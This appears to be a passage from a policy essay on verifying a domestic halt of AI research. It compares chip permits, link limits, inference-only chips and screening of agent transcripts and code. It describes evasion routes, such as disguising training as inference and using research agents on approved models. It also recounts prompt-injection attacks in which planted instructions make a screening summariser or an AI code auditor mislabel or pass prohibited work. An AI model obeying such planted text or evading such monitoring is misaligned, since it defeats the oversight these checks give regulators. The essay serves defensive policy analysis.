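Congress is close to requiring something similar. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed had agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip export measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet voted on this one. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

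The industry's objections have weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the requirements, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could meet them, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

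The draft Foster was discussing would have accepted facility inspections or company statements instead of timed signals. According to Infobae, CSET concluded in September that the signals were also the cheapest option.

None of this would do much for a domestic halt, because the Act concerns chips that leave the country, and a developer's main clusters are likely to be in Texas or Virginia. The Act also gives the government no power to turn off a diverted chip. Foster plans to go further with a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

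### Permits that run out

A licensed accelerator would work only while it held a valid permit. The permit is a short message, signed by the licensing authority, that identifies the chip and specifies how much computation it may do. The firmware checks the signature and reduces the remaining allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the firmware blocks new jobs or slows them drastically. The chip doesn't have to stay online, because an engineer could load the permit from a file.

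The government would order a halt by no longer renewing the chips' permits. Unlike the evidence described so far, this doesn't depend on anyone noticing a violation, because the chips stop when their permits expire. The delay depends on how long the permits last. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators with 30-day permits that expire on different days. When renewals stop, the average chip has 15 days left, and the site can still deliver 36 million chip-hours. With one-day permits it could deliver 1.2 million, about what a typical research project would use in 2028 on Barnett's trend. An inspector could still have the racks disconnected on the first day, and the permits would then guard against someone reconnecting them.

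The details of a permit system are easy to get wrong. A permit that allows a set amount of work but has no expiry date could be saved for use during the halt. One that has only an expiry date relies on a clock that the developer may be able to set back. It is safer for the chip to include a new random number in each request and accept only a permit issued for its latest request. The chip also needs a counter that keeps its value through a restart. The developer must also be unable to reinstall older firmware that has a valid signature from the maker but doesn't check for permits.

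Permits work less well when the order lets the company keep serving customers, because a permit covers a chip regardless of the job it runs. The government could estimate that customers need 60,000 of the 100,000 accelerators and renew permits only for those, but this would cap the hardware rather than halt research. When demand is low, such as at four in the morning, some of the 60,000 would be free for research, and the verifier would need the serving logs and reruns to tell whether they were used for it.

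Remote disabling works like an expiring permit, but it stops the chip by sending a command instead of withholding a renewal. It is quicker, but a developer can block the command by disconnecting the chip from the network, which would not keep a permit from lapsing.

These features have become known as "kill switches", and few people want one in a machine they have paid for. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied within a week that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any, because a built-in off switch would help hackers. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, sees why a kill switch would appeal to a government that can't inspect every chip, and cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024.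 But he also asks whether the rest of the world would accept an American power to shut chips down remotely.

The Chinese government's suspicion matters little when the US government is checking an American company, but it matters to Nvidia because Nvidia sells much the same chips to everyone, and a buyer in Europe or the Gulf would also wonder who controls the permits. The security objection applies within the United States too. Anyone who stole the licensing key could run chips without permission, and anyone who disrupted the licensing office for longer than a permit lasts could stop every service that depends on those chips. One-day permits allow a quick halt but leave only a day to repair such a failure. A reasonable compromise might be longer permits for accelerators that serve hospitals or banks and shorter ones for research clusters, provided the verifier can keep the two uses separate.

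### Narrow links between groups of chips

Withholding a chip's permit stops all its work, but limiting its connections mainly affects large training runs. In those runs, every GPU has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. Scher and Thiergart use this idea in their groups of 128 chips, which can answer customers over a slow outside link but can't train with other groups over it.

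The outside link has to be slower if the developer uses a training method that needs less communication. In the ordinary method, the groups exchange a full set of gradients at every step, about two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023 and tested on small models, each group trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the groups combine their changes. If they also compress those changes to a quarter of the size, half a terabyte crosses the link about every 500 steps.

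| Outside link of each group | Time to send 2 terabytes (ordinary training, every step) | Time to send 0.5 terabytes (low-communication training, every 500 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

If a step takes ten seconds, 500 steps take 83 minutes. A limit of one gigabit a second would make ordinary training impractical, but a low-communication run could send one set of changes while computing the next and hardly slow down. At ten megabits a second, the exchange would take about 80 times as long as the computing. A limit can therefore still work against low-communication training, but it has to be set closer to what customers' text requires. A group that generates 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out about three megabits a second.

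A limit this tight would inconvenience honest developers. Loading a new version of an approved model over the ten-megabit link would take 18.5 days, so someone would have to carry the weights in on disks under supervision. Services that handle video would need a higher limit, and each exception would give a training run more bandwidth to use.

American export rules show that a training team can work around a modest limit on the links between chips. To comply with the 2022 rules, Nvidia slowed the links on the H800, a version of the H100 for China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Those links still carried hundreds of gigabytes a second, so this case is weak evidence about a limit of ten megabits. A US rule of January 2026 requires companies seeking licences to export AI chips to China to report each chip's interconnect bandwidth and have an independent laboratory test its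 capabilities, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

The limit does not restrict small-scale research. One group of 128 accelerators supplies about 92,000 chip-hours in a month, enough for roughly 50 to 115 experiments the size of GPT-2's training run. The limit obstructs the later stage, when a developer tests a promising idea on a thousand or more accelerators before trusting it. It partly obstructs reinforcement learning, since the groups can produce attempts separately and need a fast connection only for the updates.

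An inspector can limit fast connections between chips in existing clusters by removing cables and sealing ports, without modifying the chips. Alternatively, each accelerator could accept fast connections only from a fixed list of neighbours, which it would recognise by their cryptographic keys. This control would still work if a technician added a cable, but it requires the chipmaker's cooperation, and the earlier warnings about firmware apply.

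### Rules the parties can update

In 2025, Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would suit more kinds of orders than a fixed bandwidth limit. Each accelerator would get a second, much simpler processor that monitors the accelerator's use and checks it against a set of rules, which the parties could update later. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both processors. The code would be open source so that a rival government or a suspicious customer could examine it.

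For a halt, a government might write the rule "run only weights whose hash is on the approved-model list, and don't change them". The developer and the government would both sign the update, and the guarantee processors would install it and block any other model from loading. When the halt ended, both parties would sign another update. If the order permitted some training, the processors could instead count the operations that went into each model, across all its jobs, and stop the work at a cap. The model's weights and the customers' data could stay in the building because the check happens beside the chip.

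A guarantee processor adds enforcement to the workload certificate. As with the certificate, the processor has to recognise training even when the code is written to disguise it. Its errors would also have worse consequences. A classifier on a power cable that wrongly flags 3% of honest runs creates paperwork, but a guarantee processor with the same error rate would shut down customer service on thousands of accelerators. A sensible first version would only sign reports, and would start blocking jobs later, once both sides knew how often it was wrong.

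Petrie and Aarne, in a companion report on the technical options, considered designs ranging from firmware changes to custom hardware, and thought that such mechanisms could be in use by 2027. They favoured placing the guarantee processor directly on the accelerator's data path, where it can monitor the data well but can't be added to chips already installed. The proposal also leaves political choices open, above all who may sign an update. A developer would fear that a temporary halt might become permanent control if the government could change the rules alone, but the developer could refuse a halt if its signature were always required.

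### Chips that can't train

The most drastic proposal is a "hardwired pause," which more than two dozen researchers described in a working paper published in early October 2026. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to stop but trust each other only as far as they can verify.

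Inference-only chips are an old idea. Google announced its first TPU, an inference chip, in 2016 and deployed a second version built for training a year later, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). There are also commercial reasons to make them. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a GPU's arithmetic units run at less than 10% of their capacity when a language model writes an answer, because the work needs a lot of memory and little arithmetic. A chip with more memory and fewer arithmetic units would serve customers more cheaply and be worse at training.

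A chip that trains slowly can still be used for small experiments. If such chips trained at a fiftieth of a GPU's speed, a developer would need five million of them to match 100,000 GPUs, which is prohibitive for a flagship model. An experiment that normally takes eight GPUs would need only 400.

A stricter design builds the model into the circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a Chinese research group's version and argues for it on energy grounds. The start-up Taalas has made a chip, the HC1, with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B wired in, and reports speeds of up to 17,000 tokens a second. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, bought Taalas in August 2026, according to reports cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026).

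The verifier has little to check on such a chip, since the base weights can't change and no other model will run. Counting the chips and confirming their type would be most of the work. The developer can still make some adjustments to the model. Taalas says that the HC1 supports fine-tuning through low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter how the model behaves. If users found a way to make the model help with cyberattacks, an adapter might fix that, though the verifier would have to check each new adapter. Where an adapter wasn't enough, the developer could filter requests and answers outside the chip, or scrap the hardware. These chips are currently a poor investment because frontier models go out of date quickly. Fithian, Holliday and a Berkeley economist argue in Mint that a pause would remove that drawback, and that the older, training-capable chips could be phased out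 as production of the new ones grew. They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use the older chips openly for declared work.

The plan depends on a narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Fithian thinks a few governments could control the supply of new chips, and that China is still some way from making every component itself.

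For chips already sold, the plan relies on registration and on the monitoring methods described in earlier sections, which Fithian admits are still in development. This doesn't worry him much because the violation he has in mind is so large. He says training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, or at least 290 million chip-hours, which would be hard to disguise as some other activity. Verifying a research halt would require detecting projects a few hundred times smaller, so the plan would be a poor substitute for checks on research even if every government signed it.

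Holliday says that the chips would rule out recursive self-improvement through training new models. That seems right, but a more basic gap remains, because an approved model could still work as a research agent on these chips, as it could under any order that allows inference. If it also stored up graded attempts for reinforcement learning, a small hidden cluster of ordinary GPUs would only need to do the weight updates. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on inference among the capacities that authorities may need, partly to prevent uncontrolled automated AI research.

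Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification. Verified training is technically harder but would let some training continue, probably including much safety research. Her post is about monitoring, but the argument applies more strongly to chips, because a monitoring scheme can be changed once verified training becomes possible, while chips that can't train will stay that way.

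The plan's proponents acknowledge other weaknesses. Policymakers may lack the patience, the census of existing chips may be incomplete, and more efficient training algorithms would make cheating easier to hide over time. Developers of the approved models could also become privileged monopolists, a suspicion that predates the paper. In September, after industry leaders called for a slowdown, Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI might be seeking regulation they could control in order to prevent competition.

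### Lead times against the length of a pause

A control is useful only if it is ready before the halt ends. The lead times below are rough estimates, except where the text names a source. They start from the day a government decides on the control and assume that the chip maker cooperates.

| Control | On chips already installed | What would need new silicon | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
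| Timed location replies | Software, on recent Nvidia chips | Support on chips that can't sign suitable reports | Weeks |
| Expiring permits | Firmware, if the maker writes and signs it | A counter and clock that resist an owner with physical access | Months for firmware |
| Narrow links between groups | Removing cables and sealing ports | A limit that the owner can't undo | Days to weeks per site |
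| Programmable rules | A weak version in firmware | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | About two years |
| Inference-only chips | None | The whole chip | A year or more, then years to replace the old fleet |

The last two rows are probably optimistic. Google's second TPU was already "well underway" in May 2016 and took another twelve months to reach deployment, even though Google didn't have to consult a treaty partner about the design. New features would also be present only in newly purchased chips, so a developer could do prohibited research on its old accelerators until they are gone.

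The pauses so far have been much shorter than that. OpenAI held back some training for a couple of weeks in August and had resumed by mid-September, and Anthropic postponed a pretraining run by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a mandatory stopgap in which companies would have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers until better rules were ready. This rule is simple enough to order without new chips, though the verifier would need to check that the customers were real.

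Competition with China limits how long the United States could sustain a halt on its own. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that stops while a follower six months behind continues. The follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes, so it takes about twelve months to catch up. New chips would therefore arrive around the time the United States lost its lead, which is the main reason the government would be able to wait for them. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from estimates of real countries, but on any similar assumptions a unilateral halt longer than about a year would be hard to defend.

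If both countries stop, the time is longer but still limited. In Gan's model, installed compute doubles every six months during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumes work, the faster it reaches the frozen frontier and the less time the other has to respond. Deterring a breakout therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In his main example, that happens after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

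On-chip controls might provide such a saving, but the agreement in the main example would already have lapsed if the controls came only with chips delivered in the third year. Under the hardwired pause, factories would instead stop making training-capable chips. The compute available for a breakout would then stop growing, and Gan's clock would advance mainly through better algorithms.

Some people think waiting for these controls is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the AI companies with broad physical access and read-only access to internal messages and work logs. A government could start inspecting its own companies sooner than two rivals could agree on inspections, and the inspectors would see the small experiments and work by AI agents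 that chip controls miss.

Neither they nor a feature in the company's declared chips would find an undeclared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *Is a pause enforceable*, compared eight proposals for off switches and treaty verification and treat detecting hidden capacity as the sub-problem that decides the outcome. Permits would help a little, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its permit lapsed, but only if the chip left the factory with the permit feature.

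Longer plans leave time to design controls into new chips. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Chips designed after the agreement could make up most of the world's fleet by the time the pause begins. A halt ordered in 2027 would have to rely on controls that technicians can add to accelerators already in use.

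## Telling permitted jobs from prohibited ones

The methods described so far detect technical features of a job, such as a weight update or the traffic on a cable. None of them measures the job's purpose, which often determines whether a research halt permits it.

The table compares the methods under an order that lets the developer serve approved models to customers, repair them and do safety research, but forbids all other training and AI research. It assumes the developer is trying to hide what it does. "Yes" means the method would usually distinguish the job from permitted work.

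| Method | Large training run | Reinforcement learning | Small experiment | Research agent on an approved model | Capability research labelled as safety work or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour account | Partly: too big for the remainder, but a false label could cover it | Partly: can pass as customer service | No: lost in the remainder | No: counts as inference | No: the developer writes the label |
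| Power and telemetry | Yes, unless smoothing hides the rhythm | Partly: updates show, attempts don't | Partly: needs a sensor on every chip | No: same arithmetic as customer service | No: same operations |
| Attested job records (not yet built) | Yes: weights change | Partly: misses stored attempts | Partly: only on chips with the approved software | No: the model is on the list | No: purpose isn't recorded |
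| Taps and reruns | Partly: miss work that sends nothing out | Partly: catch new weights, not stored attempts | No: the result fits in a kilobyte | No, unless someone reads the text | Partly: a reviewer can read code and data |
| Narrow links between groups | Yes: gradients are too large | Partly: slow the updates only | No: fits inside one group | No: sends only text | Partly: block only large runs |
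| Screening of text and code | Partly: needs the real code | Partly: graded attempts look unusual | Partly: someone has to write the code | Partly: depends on the reader's accuracy | Partly: purpose is a judgement |

Most of the "yes" entries rest on simulations or single-server tests, so the results may be weaker on a whole cluster. The research-agent column looks the worst, and better sensors wouldn't improve it.

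### Research agents and customers on the same model

One agent running on an approved model, X, might rewrite a shop's payment page for a customer while another, working for the developer's own engineers, rewrites the program that will train X's successor. None of the instruments described so far can distinguish these jobs, which differ only in their text and in who requested them. They could run on the same accelerators, even in the same batch. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argued that the effect of growing inference compute depends crucially on whether it serves outside users or feeds a training programme inside the laboratory.

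Checking which model wrote a reply takes much less compute than it used to. In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic proof of this. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. That is about forty times as fast as zkLLM, the older system described earlier, though on a newer chip. A proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as the reply, but proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the total. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all agree, so somebody would have to audit them. Even a flawless proof wouldn't show whether a job was permitted, because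 it would be equally valid whether the reply was for the training program or the payment page.

Nobody can yet reliably limit the approved-model list to models that are bad at AI research, so the verifier has to distinguish requests by who sends them. The developer could serve customers from one set of pods and its own staff, with all their agents, from a much smaller set with its own taps. The verifier would then read what crosses the boundary of the staff pods and leave nearly all the customers' text alone. Separate pods would also help when the text of a request doesn't show whether it is allowed, since help with a training script may be permitted for a university customer but prohibited for the developer's own engineer. The developer could no longer lend idle customer capacity to its staff at night.

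The order could also cap the tokens that internal accounts use. For example, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million a day. A developer that allows each of 5,000 employees 200,000 tokens a day has a daily budget of a billion, enough for about 230 such agents, which is too many for an effective halt. A daily budget of 50 million, reserved for customer support, security and repairs, would be enough for about a dozen.

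Engineers could get around both measures by opening customer accounts or asking a friendly company to open them. The verifier would have to look for customers with unusually heavy use that their business doesn't explain, and perhaps read a sample of their requests. So the separation reduces the amount of customer text at risk but doesn't eliminate the risk.

### Screening what the models read and write

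Even the small budget of 50 million tokens a day is around 37 million words, so an AI model would have to do most of the reading. Anthropic already has a system that does something similar for another purpose. Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, summarises what people use Claude for without showing analysts the conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, explain how it works:

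1. A small model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group.
4. Another model scores each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, and a score of 3 or more passes.

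This design would discard the cases that matter most for verifying a halt. If 30 conversations out of ten million concerned a new training method, they would fall below the minimum group size and the design would drop them. A verifier would have to keep these small groups, and would then lose much of the privacy protection.

That protection is also weaker than it looks. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines, using invented medical conversations as targets. They planted chats that resembled the target's and contained hidden instructions for the models that write the descriptions and summaries. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and the histories they claimed to have found were almost always correct. *Clio* (2024), the original paper, had already listed the risk that safeguards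 at several stages could fail together. Anthropic ran a pilot with external researchers in August 2026 and reported that outside testers could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations.

A government verifier could defeat most attacks of this kind by keeping the summaries to itself. The planted instructions are more worrying. If text inside a conversation can control its summary, an engineer could start every request with a passage that makes the screening model describe it as help with a spreadsheet. Annamalai and colleagues didn't try this, but their attack did get disguised information past the automatic privacy check.

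Verifiers can also look for research in code. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a way for a verifier to ask questions about private files without seeing them. The owner hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. An AI auditor starts inside a secure enclave, a protected environment provided by confidential computing, and the hardware attests to the auditor's software. The verifier sends a question, such as "Does any file added since 1 March implement a new training method?" The auditor searches and reads the files, then answers true, false, unsure or error. Both the owner and the auditor sign a hash chain of everything the auditor requested and received, so neither can later deny what the auditor read.

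Four possible answers carry two bits each, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most

$$40 \times \log_2 4 = 80 \text{ bits}.$$

Eighty bits are far too few to carry a model's weights but enough to confirm a trade secret, since one bit can answer whether the code uses a particular technique.

Rowstron tested a prototype on 21 codebases published with computer science papers, asking among other things whether the code implemented what the paper described. As a control, he also gave the auditor the wrong codebase for a paper, and it told the matching and mismatched cases apart. But these were honest research programs, and an engineer hiding a prohibited experiment would write code that is harder to audit. The owner can also plant instructions in a file telling the auditor to pass the code. Rowstron concedes that he can't prevent this without making the audit worse, and relies on the hash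 chain to preserve the evidence. Only the owner can decrypt the full log, which suits a domestic halt because a court can order the owner to do so.

The prototype has two other weaknesses for this purpose. First, an auditor small enough to run entirely inside the enclave may miss a subtle violation. Using a stronger outside model instead exposes parts of the files to the company that runs it, which for OpenAI or Anthropic could be a direct competitor. Second, the auditor reads only what the owner puts on the list, so the verifier should check that the hash of the code behind each sampled job is on that list.

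Reading people's work is more intrusive than counting chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends registration and inspection of chip factories, buyers and data centers by comparing them with the American rules for medicines such as Xanax. That comparison is fair for an inventory of chips, but it doesn't cover a program that reads engineers' requests. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, so it makes sense to start with the agents' transcripts and read engineers' email only with a warrant.

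### Reinforcement learning without an update in sight

Reinforcement learning already mixes training with inference, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as the two converge, the distinction between them may become too unreliable to base rules on.

The power tests support this. The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect mixed small adapter updates into stretches of ordinary inference, which is close to what a modest reinforcement learning run does. An extra rule for recognising updates solved most of the problem, but they had arranged their ordinary training recordings so that each five-second clip contained a complete update. In a large run, some accelerators may only produce attempts while others do all the updating. Kimpson's monitor records continuously and caught bursts of training as short as 5.1 seconds inside declared inference, so it would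 probably flag a chip that switches between producing attempts and updating. A chip that only produces attempts would have no training bursts for it to detect.

Once those accelerators load updated weights, the approved-model list exposes the run. The list doesn't close the earlier loophole of storing graded attempts to train on after the halt, but a token budget would slow that down a lot. If a model made one attempt at each of a million programming problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would need 10 billion tokens, which would take 200 days on a staff budget of 50 million a day. The text would also be easy to recognise, because it would consist of one exercise after another, each followed by a score. Customers' conversations are harder to deal with because the developer receives them legitimately and could train on them later, so the order has to specify whether the developer may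 keep them for that purpose.

### Experiments too small to find

Scher calls clusters of about eight accelerators hidden anywhere in the world "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. On the developer's declared accelerators, a probe on every chip could recognise an experiment of that size as training, but it would also raise many false alarms.

Someone also has to write the experiment's code, launch it and record the result. If agents do this on the staff pods, their transcripts will contain all of it. Automated research could therefore make small experiments easier to find, provided the agents run on monitored machines. But Scher also points out that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially models small enough for consumer hardware. An engineer using an open-weight model on a home workstation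 would leave no trace in the staff pods, so the verifier would have to rely on whistleblowers and interviews.

A government could exempt very small experiments from the order. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a precedent in arms control. In early 1963 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections gave each side a chance to spy. The two never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests. Exempting jobs below 64 accelerators, say, would allow a good deal of research, but it would spare the verifier from making accusations it couldn't support. The order would also need to limit the total compute used by exempt jobs, or a developer could run a thousand of them at once.

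### Safety research and repairs

Suppose users discover that model X will help them break into computers. The developer fixes this by fine-tuning X on 20,000 examples of polite refusals. If an engineer replaced the refusals with 20,000 solved programming problems, the same program on the same accelerators would make X better at programming. Sensor readings would be much the same in both cases.

The data and the result differ between a permitted job and a prohibited one, and the verifier can check both. A human or AI reviewer can read the 20,000 examples in the isolated room used for reruns. The verifier can test X on a fixed set of problems before and after the repair. Scher's list of mechanisms includes evaluating models for unexplained capability gains and registering research plans in advance so that a reviewer can compare the job with the plan.

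Such tests are too noisy to catch small gains. If X solves 60% of 1,000 problems, the score is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so a "repair" that secretly adds one point of programming skill would pass. Ten such repairs might add ten points. The verifier should therefore compare each new version with the one from the first day of the halt, as well as with its predecessor.

Safety research is harder to classify than repairs, because the same method can make a model both safer and more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as a safety technique, and it became a standard way of making chatbots more useful, so no reviewer could have put that work in just one category.

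A third separate cluster, reserved for permitted training, would limit the damage from a wrong judgement. With 500 accelerators, it would supply 360,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Even if every project on it were disguised capability research, a typical 2028 innovation requiring one to two million chip-hours would take about three to six months. Reviewers would still have to read the plans, because the cluster could run roughly 190 to 450 experiments the size of GPT-2's training run each month.

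### A hundred violations among a million jobs

Prohibited jobs will be rare if the halt is working at all, and this makes even a good test produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer runs a million jobs in a month, of which 100 are prohibited. A test detects 90% of prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. It flags 90 prohibited jobs and 9,999 permitted ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. In general, if $p$ is the share of jobs that are prohibited, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

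$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the flagged jobs to be prohibited. The power and telemetry classifiers have far higher rates. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, with a rate of 3%, would raise 30,000 false alarms here.

Running flagged jobs through another test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the previous test's. The table assumes that every test has the same error rates as above and that a job counts as flagged only if it fails all of them.

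| Independent tests | Prohibited jobs flagged | Permitted jobs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

If each flagged job takes a person an hour to investigate, one test creates a month's work for about 63 people, and two tests create a month's work for just over one person. In practice the two tests' errors will overlap. A current probe and a program that reads code probably fail for different reasons, but two language models that read the same code may well misunderstand it in the same way. The errors will also affect some staff more than others. Nobody will mistake a contract summary for AI research, but a safety researcher who trains small models every day could be flagged every day.

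Requiring repeated evidence also reduces false alarms. Kimpson's monitor checks the chip's electrical current in five-second windows and wrongly flags about 0.6% of the windows in which the chip is generating answers. It raises an alarm only when three out of five successive windows are flagged, and with that rule it raised none during a day's test recordings of that work. Its single false alarm came while the chip was idle. The rule works for signals that last, but it might miss an experiment that ends within a few seconds.

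A poor test can still be useful, because the verifier doesn't have to investigate every job the test flags. If reviewers picked 500 of the 10,089 flagged jobs at random, they would have a 99% chance of including at least one real violation, compared with 5% if they picked 500 from all million jobs without a test. A developer that has to stay hidden would struggle to accept a 99% risk. If there were only one violation, reviewers would find it less than 5% of the time, so they should examine the largest flagged jobs first.

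Someone has to decide how many jobs to open and how many violations to risk missing, and statistics alone can't determine either number. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the proposals for three and seven inspections a year didn't come from seismologists either. War on the Rocks describes both as political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and argues that each increase in assurance may expose more sensitive information. Each additional job that reviewers open shows them more of a company's code or a customer's text.

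### Inference first, or training as well

An order that forbids all training would avoid most of the difficult judgements above, which has led to a dispute over which tools to build first. Lui notes that the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in its scenario *AI 2040*, would start with inference-only verification and add verified training later. According to Astral Codex Ten, data centers that train models would then have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their runs, and be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

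The main reason for this order of work is that inference is easier to contain and rerun than training. If a pause began with a shutdown of data centers, as David (in Somerville) expects, this order would also restore the most valuable service first.

Lui warns against staking most of the effort on inference-only checks, but this doesn't imply that she thinks them useless or wants to rush into training verification. If the tools can verify only inference when a government needs them, the government must either forbid all training or accept some that it can't check. Forbidding all training would stop repairs and much safety research, while accepting unchecked training would leave a gap for capability research. Training verification takes time to develop, so neglecting it now would limit the kinds of halt available later.

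One reply, in the discussion under the LessWrong version of Cankaya's system overview, is to verify inference first and audit finished models until training verification is ready. Audits can reveal that a model performs better than its declared training would explain. But they happen only after training, and they cover only the models that the developer hands over.

Another reply is that inference-only checks only need to work temporarily. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists conditions that would each probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, such as wiping the memory every few minutes or rerunning outputs well enough to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%. The essay guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around these limits, and that governments could use that time to develop better checks.

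Both conditions are far from being met. Amodo's fastest estimate for wiping a server is 43 minutes, not counting its disks. The rerun method of Rinberg and colleagues left hidden capacity of up to 0.5% of traffic. That is fifty times too much if this figure and the required one measure the same thing, although exact reruns might close most of the gap. The guess of a year also assumes no rapid AI-driven research, but research agents running on the approved models could spend that year looking for a way around the limits.

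A government checking its own companies can allow a small amount of training on a separate cluster, put inspectors in the room and read all the code, which would be unthinkable between Washington and Beijing. This crude form of training verification needs no new cryptography, but it works only while the cluster is small enough for people to follow what it runs. A government that wanted to allow large training runs would need the tools Lui is worried about.

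Neither approach deals with research that needs hardly any compute. Scher argues for restricting research directly because AI progress comes from chips, data and algorithms, and if governments control only the chips, the other two will keep improving. The best counterargument is that many ideas from low-compute research need large tests, which a halt would still prevent. Scher acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows how far a shortage of compute holds back frontier research, and that studies of automated research have produced conflicting results on this question. Some critics of Plan A want to restrict what researchers may publish or teach each other. This would cover ideas that compute accounting can't detect, but it would seriously harm open debate about the risks.

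A halt of a few months is more likely to create a backlog. The developer's staff could come back with dozens of untested ideas, eager to test them all at once. Doing so would take thousands of accelerators, so a government that kept the meters and code reviews in place for the first months after the halt would have a good chance of noticing the tests.

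## Putting the checks into operation and handling alarms

A government can order a halt faster than its inspectors can count 100,000 accelerators, and the network taps they would want aren't on the market. It therefore has to decide what happens to machines it can't check yet. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, would by default require owners to power off any AI hardware that current methods can't verify. Inspectors would have to keep confirming that it is off.

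A domestic order could copy that default and make an exception for customer service, which few governments would cut off for months. The developer would get other machines back as the checks for them started working.

| Stage | Checks that work by then | Claim the verifier can support | What stays off until the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | Disconnected racks, preserved logs, hashes of all saved weights | The named racks have drawn no power since the order | All training, all research racks, staff use of research agents |
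| First weeks | Inventory, chip-hour account, sealed rack meters | No run the size of a new flagship model took place on the listed clusters | Research racks, apart from a small supervised cluster for repairs |
| Following months, perhaps a year or two | Taps and reruns on the serving pods | Approved models produced the answers, apart from a small share that sampling could miss | Large training runs, and any pod without a tap |
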